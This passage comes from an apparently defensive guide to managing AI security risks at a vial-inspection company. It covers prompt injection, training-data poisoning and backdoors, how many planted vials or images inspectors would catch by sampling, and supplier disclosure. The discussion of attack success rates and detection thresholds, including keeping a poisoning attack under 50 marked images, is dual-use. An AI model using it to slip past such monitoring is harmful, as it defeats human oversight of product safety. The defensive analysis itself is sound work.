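Ordinary code enforces all of these limits, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the next injection is. The code could still have a bug that the 50 summaries don't reveal, but the company can find and fix it in the usual way.

The stand-in test does not deal with false numbers. Only someone who reads the original carefully will notice a false number that is within the limits. Suppose a strong attacker succeeds 20% of the time and reviewers who have the original miss 5% of false numbers. About 1% of attempts would then end in a wrong approval, compared with 20% if reviewers relied on the summary. The company can measure its reviewers' miss rate by planting false summaries, as it might already do to monitor them.

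For the inspection model, the company could limit the number of marked vials that an attacker can get through before someone notices. To have a 95% chance of catching an attack that gets 100 cracked vials past the model in a batch of 100,000, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 accepted vials. If that is too many, examining 600 would give the same chance of catching an attack that gets 500 through. The quality department, rather than the data scientists, should choose between the two because the choice is about patient safety.

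### What suppliers disclose

Much of the evidence about a hosted model has to come from the host. Developers of large models often publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives attack success rates with and without additional safeguards, and the number of attempts the attackers had. It does not give the rate of omissions from certificate summaries, which is the rate the vial company needs most, so the company has to measure that itself.

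System cards help less with poisoning. Kressel and colleagues observe that vendors describe the contents of their enormous training sets poorly, leaving most buyers with little or no way to judge the risks of running a model. A host also has good reasons to withhold the details of its filters, since attackers could use those details.

An audit report instead covers whether the supplier's controls worked as described. An auditor might confirm that only approved staff can change the training data without learning whether that data contains planted documents. HITRUST argues that AI risks may not show up in ordinary vendor questionnaires or broad assurance reports. The argument is reasonable, though HITRUST sells an alternative to them.

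A supplier can get a HITRUST certificate without fully implementing every requirement, so the customer should ask for the full report and check which product it covers. HITRUST explains that the certificate must belong to whoever runs the system, so the vial company can't have its host's model certified on the host's behalf. If the host takes part in HITRUST's scheme for sharing results, the company can rely on the host's assessment for all or part of 25 of the 44 requirements. Those 25 don't include finding threats, modelling them or testing against them.

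The company can also ask for specific records. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends that suppliers have an independent assessment at least once a year and keep evidence, such as training datasets, security configurations and output tests, in a form that links each model version to its training data. A small customer is unlikely to see the datasets, but it can ask whether the link exists. Without it, the host could not work out which models a poisoned document had affected.

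If the host refuses to answer, the company should record the refusal and not turn it into a "low" risk score. An entry might read:

- Question: how does the host screen training text for planted documents?
- Answer, 2 November 2026: confidential.
- Assumption: the model may contain a backdoor.
- Limit on harm: the tool can't send data or change records, and reviewers open the original before approving a batch.
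- Next review: 2 May 2027, or earlier if the model changes.

The assumption prevents the company from labelling difficult questions "dependent on a supplier" and leaving them unanswered. If the company could not tolerate a backdoor in the model even with these limits, it should use the tool for less important work or find another host.

### Does the file improve security?

A company could fill in every entry and be no safer. Purolea Cosmetics Lab had plenty of AI-written documents but had never validated its process. A long file can also give managers false confidence and take staff time away from relabelling images. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an assessment by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that in the firm's experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. However, teams that share a vocabulary can also treat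 security as a checkbox exercise.

HITRUST's report that 99.62% of the environments it certified stayed free of breaches is the most impressive-looking figure on the other side, but it is weak evidence for a file like the vial company's. HITRUST sells the certificates, and companies that seek one probably already care more about security. HITRUST does not compare them with similar companies that lack a certificate. The figure also covers information security in general, and a poisoned model that nobody has discovered would not count as a breach. No published study seems to have compared attacks on companies that document machine-learning threats with attacks on similar companies that don't.

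The case of the European company whose AI tool underrated one site's deviations supports both sides. None of the staff's signatures stopped the error, but the stored ratings let a periodic review find it months later.

Whether a security file is more than paperwork depends largely on how specific its entries are. The claim that inspectors will notice a shared mark when they relabel 1,500 images is easy to test, while "the company protects its training data against tampering" is too vague to test. The quality department can take a copy of a delivery, add 200 images with an unusual mark and false labels, and give the inspectors their usual sample without telling them. The sample will probably contain about six of the planted images. If the inspectors correct the labels but don't notice the mark, the control doesn't work as described. The company must delete the copy afterwards so that nobody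 trains a model on it.

The company should restrict access to the file, because an attacker could learn from it which attacks are likely to succeed. A labelling contractor who read the entry on poisoning, for example, would know to mark fewer than 50 images.
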